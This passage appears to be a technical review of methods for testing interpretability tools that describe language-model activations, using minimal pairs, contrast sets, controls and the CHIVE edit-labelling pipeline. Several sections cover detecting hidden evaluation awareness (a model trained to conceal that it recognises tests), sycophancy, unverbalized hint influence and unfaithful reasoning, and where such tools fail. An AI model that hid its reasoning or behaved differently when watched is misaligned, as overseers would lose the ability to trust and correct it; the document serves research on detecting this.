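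A fair comparison between paired and unpaired training data has to account for the variety of contexts. With 10,000 training examples, a paired dataset has 5,000 different contexts and an unpaired one can have 10,000, and variety also helps training. Training on a third dataset, with 10,000 unrelated sentences in which each known cue appears equally often with each answer, would show whether balancing the known cues is enough to get the benefit of pairs. If the description model trained on pairs still did better, the likely reason would be that pairs also balance cues nobody had thought of.

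It may also matter when the pairs are added to training. Bauer and colleagues added a final stage of training on narrow tasks, and the oracles never outperformed simple linear probes on those tasks. Training on a dataset of city swaps would be narrow in the same way. Mixing pairs that cover many different attributes into the main training data looks safer, though none of these studies compared the two approaches.

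## Testing whether descriptions follow the change

Minimal pairs offer a simple test of any description model, regardless of how it was trained. When the edited attribute changes, the model's answer should change too. A good score can have several causes, so the test needs controls as well as a scoring rule.

### Pair accuracy, flips and stays

Pair accuracy counts the pairs on which both answers are right. Two other rates measure whether a description model's answers change within a pair. The flip rate is the share of pairs with different right answers on which the model gives two different answers. The stay rate is the share of no-change pairs on which it gives the same answer twice. Answers do not need to be right to count toward either rate. A model that answers "Norway" for Lyon and "France" for Oslo is wrong both times, but the pair still counts toward the flip rate.

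The table works out these rates for four imaginary description models on balanced yes/no questions.

| Description model | Single inputs right | Pair accuracy | Flip rate | Stay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "No" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Is right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| Is right on 60% of pairs and answers "No" to both members of the rest | 80% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

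The model with independent errors gets both members right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It gets both wrong 4% of the time, which also counts as a flip.

The last two models are equally accurate on single inputs, but one makes random mistakes and the other fails to detect the change in 40% of pairs. This difference is clear in the stay rate but barely visible in pair accuracy.

On yes/no questions with opposite answers, the flip rate $f$ and the accuracy $s$ on single inputs determine pair accuracy:

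$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{f + 2s - 1}{2}$$

This follows because $2s-1$ is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong, and $f$ is the sum of those shares. At 80% accuracy on single inputs, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If it is near 60%, the model often gives both members of a pair the same answer.

The flip and stay rates should be interpreted together. If a description model ignores the activations, it changes its answer equally often on both kinds of pair, so the two rates add up to 100%, as they do for the first two models in the table. This also holds for open questions, provided both kinds of pair use the same questions. A sum above 100% is evidence that the answers depend on the activations.

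Open questions need a stricter marking rule. Karvonen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or an accepted equivalent, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". Under that rule, a model that always answers "France or Norway" would have perfect pair accuracy. The marker should therefore also reject any answer that contains the value for the other member of the pair. A vague answer such as "somewhere in Europe" then fails, and nobody has to judge how vague it is.

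### Contrast sets

Scoring related inputs together is older than description models. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed it for tests of language understanding in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, because they were concerned that models could do well on ordinary test sets by exploiting the habits of the people who wrote them. For example, 2 is the most common answer to "How many" questions in DROP, a set of questions about numbers in a passage.

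Their remedy was to take an existing test example and make small edits that usually change the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model passes a set only if it answers every example in it correctly, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. For sets of two, contrast consistency is the same as pair accuracy.

Researchers who knew each dataset well made the edits, mostly in one to three minutes per example. They covered ten datasets, five of which are in the table. The figures are percentages on each dataset's usual measure.

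| Task | Edits per set | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Questions about numbers in a passage (DROP) | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Statements about two images (NLVR2) | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Grammatical structure (UD English) | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

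Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that other team members had edited, and found that the edited examples were not simply harder. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after. Their largest drop was from 95.2% to 88.4%, on questions about whom or what a passage refers to.

Consistency is most informative when compared with the figure that independent errors would produce. For film reviews, that figure is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, almost exactly what the model achieved. For grammatical structure, it is 30%, but the parser achieved only 17.3%. The parser had to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words belong with "talks", but if the sentence ends "with great urgency", that phrase belongs with "demanded". Gardner and colleagues conclude that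 the parser almost always made the same choice, whatever came after "with". This is the same fault as answering "No" to everything, and the parser's 95.7% score on a standard benchmark did not reveal it.

They also warn against using a model's answers to choose the edits, because this biases the test towards that model's quirks. Builders of pairs for description models can't follow this advice completely, since they have to check that the edit affects the target model. They can at least avoid choosing pairs based on the answers of the description model being tested.

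### Controls on the source of the answer

To measure how well the questions can be answered from the text alone, a tester can put the same questions to a text-only reader, an ordinary language model that receives the text instead of the activations. The tester should run two versions. The first receives only the tokens whose activations the description model receives. If these tokens are the same in both members of a pair, this version gives the same answer for both and has a pair accuracy of zero. The second also receives the earlier instruction, and its score shows how well a description model could do by recovering that instruction perfectly.

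The comparison also has to be fair to the description model, because a test that gives it too few activations can underestimate it. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the last activation, and 2.10 when it had the last 50. The second score was better than that of Qwen3-8B's own answers given the full text.

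Swapping activations between members of a pair is another control, but it adds nothing when the description model's prompt is the same for both members, because giving the model Oslo's activations in place of Lyon's just repeats the Oslo item. The swap becomes informative when something else differs, such as the number of placeholders or a snippet of text in the prompt. The answer should then depend only on the activations. A tester can also swap the activation at a single position. If the answer changes only when the city's own activation is swapped, the description model is probably relying on that word, and text inversion becomes a more likely explanation.

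The last two controls are an untrained reader and a change in the order of the answer options. An untrained reader is a copy of the target model that receives the activations in the same way but has not been trained to describe them. Comparing the trained reader with it shows what the training contributed. The order of the options matters because a model may tend to pick whichever comes first. If the question is "France or Norway?" for Lyon and "Norway or France?" for Oslo, a model that always picks the first option has perfect pair accuracy. The tester should therefore use the same wording for both members, then repeat the pair with the options reversed.

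### A hidden state with an answer key

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested activation oracles using an untrained reader and both orders. They studied whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which it may do without saying so. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised a test, and to leave this recognition out of its written reasoning. The sign gave them the correct answer for each prompt. They built the oracle on the original Qwen model, so the oracle had never learned what the sign meant.

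The oracle received activations from before the sign appeared and had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". Donnelly and colleagues scored the choice with each option listed first and also averaged the two orders. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that led to the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that did not.

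The trained oracle did best when the question named deployment first and the activations came from three quarters of the way up the model. Its median AUC over four benchmarks was then 0.632, against 0.362 for the untrained reader with the same question. Much of this gap depends on the choice of question. When they also let the untrained reader use the best of its 18 versions, it reached 0.580, so they conclude that oracle training adds little.

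The untrained reader's figure is also misleading because an AUC far below one half means that the scores carry information but tend to rank examples in the wrong order. On BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, its AUC was 0.196. Reversing its scores would give 0.804, higher than the oracle's 0.716. On another benchmark, reversal would give 0.706, against the oracle's 0.702. On these two benchmarks, training may mainly have corrected the direction of a signal already present in the untrained reader's scores.

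The BBH result also has a simpler explanation. Every BBH prompt in the study began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The fine-tuned model put the sign in 83.3% of its BBH replies when told in the system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation, and in 0.9% when told that it was not. A minimal pair that used the same problem with each statement would remove the first-word clue, because the problem would begin with the same word both times and an oracle that relied on that word would fail.

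### When the scores follow the change but the answers do not

Pair accuracy can underrate a description model whose scores contain the right information. In the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, the oracle's tendency to answer "No" kept its accuracy at 50%, but its AUC was 0.83. They think the same tendency explains why Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found oracles little better than chance at this task.

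Accuracy and the AUC are both computed from the oracle's raw score (logit) for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". Accuracy depends on whether this difference is above zero, while the AUC depends only on how the difference ranks the inputs. Bauer and colleagues also found the AUC less sensitive to the wording of the question, and recommend it for all yes/no tasks in AObench, their benchmark for activation oracles.

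Minimal pairs allow a closer comparison. Suppose the score for pair $i$ and value $v$ of the edited attribute is

$$s_{i,v} = b + k_i + t_v$$

where $b$ is the oracle's general leaning towards "Yes" or "No", $k_i$ the effect of the shared context, and $t_v$ the effect of the attribute. Subtracting the score of one member from that of the other removes both $b$ and $k_i$. The AUC removes only $b$, because it compares inputs with different contexts.

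Two pairs show the difference. In the first, the member whose right answer is "Yes" scores −2 and the other scores −4. In the second, the scores are −6 and −8, in the same order. The oracle answers "No" all four times, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero. The AUC is 0.75, because the "Yes" member of the second pair scores lower than the "No" member of the first. The share of correctly ordered pairs is 100%, because the "Yes" member scores higher within each pair.

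This measure has a chance level of 50%. It counts even a difference of 0.01 as a success, so a tester should compare the differences with those on no-change pairs. It also requires both members of a pair, but an auditor with a single suspicious transcript has to decide from one score, which requires a sensible threshold. If the oracle orders pairs well but has low pair accuracy, the tester can set a threshold on some of the pairs and measure pair accuracy again on the rest.

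Free-text answers have no such score, but repeated sampling provides a rough one. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed, 94.3% of the agreed answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions remained. A pair remains only if both members pass the filter, so if the two passed independently, fewer than 4% of pairs would remain. A tester who allows such abstentions should report both how many pairs remain and the accuracy on them.

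### Facts that are not in the prompt

These scores don't rule out text inversion, but experiments can measure how much of the text a description model could recover. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model and had it answer the factual questions Pan and colleagues had used to test their description model. When the reconstructions used all the activations, the answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained description model's. When they used only the last activation, the answers were right 26% of the time.

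A tester could use the same technique to audit a set of minimal pairs by training a model to reconstruct the input from the activations the description model will receive, then counting how often it recovers "Lyon" and "Oslo". If it recovers both in 90% of pairs, a pair accuracy of 90% could come entirely from inversion. A low count would be weaker evidence, since a better reconstruction model might recover more.

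In PersonaQA, Li and colleagues' set of invented people, the test prompt contains only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". Even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt from the activations would therefore reveal no other facts about the person.

Besides the original and shuffled versions, a third version used invented countries, foods and other attributes too. The target model learned them, but the description model trained on LatentQA named none of them correctly. This is a severe test, because the description model would have had to spell out a made-up word it had never seen.

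Li and colleagues then taught the description model the invented facts before training it to describe activations. Its accuracy over six attributes rose to an average of 24%, but it averaged 27% when given activations from a target model that had never learned the facts. Guessing accounts for some of this accuracy, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Knowledge in the target model did not raise the score, however, which suggests that the description model's answers came from its own knowledge.

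Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test gave better results. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 14% as they widened the oracle's training data. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model. They suggest that Claude may have absorbed the facts differently, or that the way they trained its oracle may be the cause. Among other changes, they adjusted all of that oracle's weights and replaced the old vector at each placeholder instead of adding to it.

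Nobody knows what the best possible score would be. Only three to five people share a typical attribute value, too few to train a linear probe for comparison. Li and colleagues could train one on a related dataset, where it reached about 25%. The fine-tuned target models scored only about 55% on the yes/no questions, and the Llama and Qwen oracles did better, so the activations may contain some information that the target models fail to use.

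Neither group reported pair accuracy. If errors were independent, 14% accuracy on single questions would become 2% on pairs, and 35% would become 12%. A test on pairs would therefore need to use many questions or compare scores within each pair.

PersonaQA could supply an especially strict pair. A researcher would train two copies of a target model on different shufflings of the same people, then run "My name is Maria Silva" through both. The tokens and anything the name suggests would be the same in both cases, so a description model that gives the right country for each copy must have used something that differs between their activations. Li and colleagues recommend a similar approach, collecting inputs on which the target model and the description model would themselves give different answers.

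### Pairs without an answer key

For some of the most important questions, nobody can give the right answer for either member of a pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used a natural language autoencoder to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They changed the conditions and predicted only the direction in which the estimate should move. They had also run five evaluations with known answers, but they concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of them.

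One experiment resembles a minimal-pair test. Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, without changing the tasks or the system prompts. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's response and counted the transcript as suspicious if any description mentioned a test. On all eleven evaluations, the rewritten prompts produced no more suspicious transcripts than the originals. Several differences were within the noise, partly because some evaluations had few suspicious transcripts to begin with.

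In another experiment, they added a vector to the model's activations that pushed it towards or away from the idea of being tested. The vector came from a matched pair of prompts, one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the estimate rose when they pushed towards the idea and fell when they pushed away from it. This is stronger evidence than the rewriting, because the prompts were the same. The model still wrote a new response each time, so the verbalizer may have detected some of the change from the response's wording.

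Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the estimate moves in the right direction. If descriptions mark 20% of transcripts as suspicious, the model does not necessarily suspect a test 20% of the time. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the estimate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 positions are a small sample of a long response. The same sampling rule applies to both members of a pair, so comparing them is safer than relying on either figure alone.

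### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use but object to calling it a belief. Evaluation prompts tend to be artificial, and many have a recognisable format, so a state that represented only the format would respond to the same changes in the same direction. The experiments therefore support the claim that a state exists, but they don't test whether the verbalizer describes it correctly.

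They argue more broadly that a description can do two separate jobs. It can identify an activation, by giving enough information to distinguish it from others, and it can characterise it, by stating what it does in the model. For example, a description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only through the direction in which the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

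The autoencoder's results offer some support. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, reconstruction worsened more if the claim was true than if it was false. Among false claims, deleting one on a related subject worsened reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that a score that measured truth would not favour a false claim for being close to the subject. But all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what a state does.

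Minimal pairs can answer the part of this objection that concerns rival properties. To separate a belief about testing from the format of the prompt, a dataset builder needs four versions of an input: a test and an ordinary request, each in exam format and in conversational format. The description should change when only the purpose changes and stay the same when only the format does, so versions that differ only in format form a no-change pair. If the description changes with the format, the claim about belief has failed.

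If the state follows the purpose of the input, it could still be a belief that this is a test, a memory of the word "evaluation", or a tendency to answer more carefully. The Lyon and Oslo pair has the same problem. "The model is recalling that Lyon is in France" and "The model is about to write 'France'" both change correctly with the city, but they describe the activation as doing different things. A pair also cannot test any part of a description that is the same for both members. Gardner and colleagues noted a similar limit in their contrast sets, which can reveal a model's faults but cannot confirm that it has none.

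To find out what a state does, researchers have to change it and observe the target model. Šekrst and Geld propose doing this with the autoencoder itself. A researcher edits one claim in a description, uses the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and adds the difference between them to the target model's activations. If the edit hardly changes the vector, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the claim. Otherwise, researchers should be able to predict from the claim how the model's behaviour will change.

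In a similar earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and then the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations, Claude gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction, so the result shows that the state affects the choice but not that the state is a belief.

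A minimal pair would allow a further check on this method by supplying a real activation difference. A researcher could run the model on two prompts, one that rewards even numbers and one that penalises them, subtract one activation from the other, and compare the result with the vector from the edited description. If the two vectors point in similar directions and have similar effects on the model's choices, the edit has reproduced at least part of the effect of changing the prompt.

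## Pairs labelled by a change in the model's behaviour

Google's Gemma-3-27B often misreads the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For example, randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. When a user asked Gemma to explain a script containing this function, it treated max as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses and gave a range such as 2 to 9. After researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

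The two prompts form a minimal pair, but the label records that the edit changed what the target model did. This differs from the Lyon and Oslo label, which is based on a fact stated in the text. The function returns 2 to 11 under either set of names, so for the question "What does the function return?" this would be a no-change pair. A description model cannot get the behavioural label from text inversion alone, because even if it recovers every word of the prompt, it still has to work out how Gemma responds to those words.

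The example comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the original work on activation oracles. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a target model and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. The table gives some of the edits CHIVE tried on randomNum, with the label each would receive under the rules below.

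| Edit | Share of responses with the mistake | Did the edit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | Yes |
| Rename only max | 17% | Yes |
| Rename only min | 7% | Yes |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | Unclear, so no label |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | No |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | No |

Renaming either parameter removes most of the mistakes, so the error depends on the two names appearing together.

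### How CHIVE labels an edit

The pipeline starts from several thousand prompts, most of them from real user conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether the response puts the top of the range at or near max. Another model applies the same question to every later response, so the rates are comparable.

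Opus then investigates by editing the prompt, sampling 30 new responses, comparing the two rates and trying another edit, usually 10 to 15 times in all. Each investigation costs about $2. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues keep the investigations that score at least 8. They take their labels only from the measured rates, because the explanation may be partly wrong or miss a cause.

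Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims. A claim states that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Edits with a measured change between 15 and 50 points produce no claim.

The gap between the thresholds protects the labels from sampling noise. A rate measured on 30 responses has a standard error of at most 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most 13. An edit with no effect would be labelled true only if the measured difference were almost four standard errors from zero. For training data, the researchers saved money by sampling only 10 responses per prompt. The standard error of the difference can then reach 22 points, so more of those labels are probably wrong.

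The false claims serve as no-change pairs. They are hard because each concerns an edit that the investigator thought might matter. For example, adding a comment to explain the two parameters barely helped prevent the mistake, though it looks like a good way to do so.

An edit to a long transcript can easily change more than intended. To catch this, a model without access to the results compares the two versions, describes the difference and flags any edit that changes several things at once. About 90% of claims pass. Another agent then redoes the edit from the description alone, and about 90% of claims pass that check too. This second check filters out cases where the behaviour depends on the exact wording of the edit.

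A third filter removes far more claims. A judge rates how concrete each claim's cause is, and the filter drops those with a vague cause, such as a claim that a story's heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after any small change to the prompt. For Gemma, the three filters and a step that balances true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining claims over-represent behaviour with an easily named cause, which should make the test easier for an interpretability tool.

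### Activation tools gave no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In one condition it had no tool, making it a text-only reader. In the others it could query a tool up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle questions about any stretch of the transcript, or request a natural language autoencoder's descriptions at up to 32 positions per query. The third tool was a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a small number of features, each with a short label.

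None of them helped. The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

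The researchers tried to overturn this result by repeating the test with Qwen3-8B as the target, allowing more queries and more positions, removing the filters, and having Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. The tools still gave no advantage.

The tools did influence the predictor. With the natural language autoencoder, it changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. This looks more like a general shift towards scepticism than the result of new information.

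The autoencoder's descriptions were helpful in some individual cases and misleading in others. In one, Gemma had wrongly explained a line of decompiled code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The claim being tested was that Gemma would explain the line differently without the surrounding code, but it gave the same explanation. The descriptions had pointed to this result, since they mentioned compiler optimisation at every token and decompilers at none. In another case, Gemma had called a tool with the Twitch channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that token were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions may well have been true of the activation, but they misled the predictor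 about why Gemma used that name.

The descriptions almost never contained a causal statement. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge search the autoencoder's output for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and it found one for 3 of the 479 edits that mattered (0.6%). Covering every token of the transcript, not just the positions the predictor had chosen, raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered, but also for 30% of those that didn't. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUC by 0.001.

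### A simpler test with misleading hints

CHIVE's transcripts are long, and the behaviour in them has many possible causes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a single possible cause, a black square marking one option in a multiple-choice question. Qwen3-8B sees 31 questions, with the square on the correct option in the first 30 and on a wrong option in the last. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, the square may have misled it, or it may not have known the answer anyway.

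To find out which, they removed the misleading square and asked again. An item counts as influenced if Qwen chooses the marked option with the square and answers correctly without it. It counts as uninfluenced if Qwen gives the same wrong answer both times. They sampled five answers to each version and dropped items where fewer than four agreed. This left 438 influenced and 438 uninfluenced items, matched on difficulty. All of them contain a misleading square and end in a wrong answer, so neither feature distinguishes the two groups. The paired-mark test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar, but it is about whether the squares mark correct answers, a fact about the text.

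A judge then reads the autoencoder's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled descriptions of other items, and estimates the probability that the square influenced Qwen.

Bazzani and Mossing also improved the autoencoder. The standard version reads one activation, from layer 24. Theirs reads the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the same position, plus a learned weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier positions. In the last 50 rounds of training, a judge also rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. (When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.) The new version did better on most of their tests, including naming a secret word and making accurate claims about the text.

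It did no better on the hint test. The score rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, but after that neither further training nor any change in the recipe affected it. The autoencoder can reveal other things that are hard to get from Qwen directly. For example, Qwen was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. So the difficulty seems to lie with the kind of question used in the hint test.

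### Whether the cause is in the activations

Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for their null result. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need access to the model's weights or circuits. Current tools may also fail to extract information that is there, and training them on CHIVE's data might help. Or the predictor may need better instructions for using the tools.

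Bazzani and Mossing lean towards the first explanation for the hint test, partly because of CHIVE. Their other results show that the training objective can also be the problem. Descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems became less useful after the first 100 rounds, even though reconstruction of the activations kept improving. The cause of a behaviour may likewise contribute little to reconstruction.

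Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, provide evidence that at least the influence of a hint is present in the activations. Their prompts describe a moral dilemma, with or without a hint that its author is in the wrong. The hint reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a keyword-assisted search found mentions of it in only 113 of 500 responses. For each pair of prompts, they kept the response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They then trained a small module to edit the activations halfway up the model so that one prompt would produce the other's probabilities.

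The edits that mattered most were often at unremarkable tokens such as line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question. Swapping in the original model's activations at these tokens confirmed that a substantial part of the influence passes through them. A predictor choosing 32 positions to inspect might well skip a line break. But skipped positions can't fully explain the CHIVE results, because descriptions of every token hardly ever stated a cause either.

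They also compared two training targets for the module. When it learned to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead of its output probabilities, it matched the activations better but the behaviour worse. For the DeepSeek model, it recovered only 20.4% of the difference in output, down from 47.8%. Evidently, the parts of an activation that most affect a reconstruction score are not always the parts that drive behaviour.

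Even so, an activation can carry the effect of a suggestion without recording where the effect came from. If the suggestion makes the model lean towards "in the wrong", the activation at a line break may represent only that leaning, and it might be very similar in a model that reached the same view by itself. A description model could not then tell the two cases apart from that activation alone, although comparing the activations from both members of the pair would reveal the difference.

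CHIVE does not allow that comparison, because its tools may only read activations from the original prompt. The restriction is reasonable, since a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment that produced the label, and one that could change activations could approximate that experiment. But the restriction also excludes the methods best suited to causal questions, and it leaves the best achievable score unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

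Researchers can also measure the change in behaviour directly for $2, so they don't need a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a stand-in for questions with no clean edit, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour. If a tool fails when the answer is known, it deserves less trust when the answer is unknown. One reply is that these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. Given only a description of the behaviour, two older Claude models named the same cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every case. In these cases, at least, choosing between hypotheses was harder than suggesting them.

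### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The same claims can be used as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a target model one of its own transcripts, followed by a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No". Unlike the description models discussed so far, this model reads the transcript as ordinary text, without injected activations. Any information about its own internal state would have to come from processing the transcript again.

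Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. This held even for conversations from an automated red-teaming tool, which look quite different from the training data.

Both models also improved at reporting whether a hint had changed their answer, which the training had not targeted. In one test, users gave an opinion on a moral question. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that its verdict would change without the opinion. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and in 9% of the others. On multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still often reported influence where there was none. The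 larger model gave almost no false alarms, but it identified only 11% of the influenced verdicts and 45% of the influenced multiple-choice answers.

Training on full explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident but often wrong. A yes/no label from a measured edit seems more reliable to learn from than a written account of the cause.

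*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses similar pairs to train the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Only one member of each pair contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The target model answers both. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning for the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the target model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and training favours the rewritten version over the original.

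They score the result with a measure that, like pair accuracy, gives no credit for a constant answer:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})}$$

Here TPR is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset, TPR rose from 12% to 87%, with an FPR below 3%.

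With more general pairs, in which a language model wrote a related question, the gain was only about 2 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is plain accuracy and the researchers selected questions where the simulator and the target disagreed. Still, training on cue pairs had fairly narrow effects. Training on cues that support an answer raised the score on new cues of that type, but even direct training on cues that oppose an answer raised the score only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between cue pairs and general pairs. Training on CHIVE's more varied edits did transfer to hints, which suggests that variety matters, though the two studies trained models to produce different outputs.

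### Whether a model can explain itself better than others can

A model that predicts its own behaviour may have learned general facts about that behaviour from its training examples, as any outsider could. Or it may have privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. The usual test is to train a copy of the target model and a different model on the same data about the target. If the copy predicts the target's behaviour better, that is evidence of privileged access.

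Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 24,000 claims in each direction. The outsider did as well as the copy both times.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that created PersonaQA, found the opposite with the same two models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and trained each model to state whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the answer would then be. The table gives the share of cases where both parts were right.

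| Target | Explained by Qwen | Explained by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 63.8% |

Each target's best explainer was its own copy. Without training, Qwen managed only 8.9% on itself, so this ability doesn't come for free.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that privileged access may be fragile, and an earlier hint study with other models had found none. The second is that a model may first need to learn how the target generally behaves, which takes far more examples for CHIVE's varied edits than for a single kind of hint. The form of the question may also matter. In the test by Li and colleagues, the explainer has to name the answer that the target would give without the hint. A copy of Qwen can find that answer, even when it is a mistake, by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn Qwen's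 mistakes from examples. This gives the copy an advantage that requires no insight into why the hint worked.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a subtler sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B on labels describing how it had behaved before training, with a penalty that kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones. Its behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the labels became false. In those cases its explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although training had rewarded descriptions of the old behaviour. A copy of the original Qwen3-8B, trained on labels for the new behaviour, explained that behaviour less well than the drifted model did.

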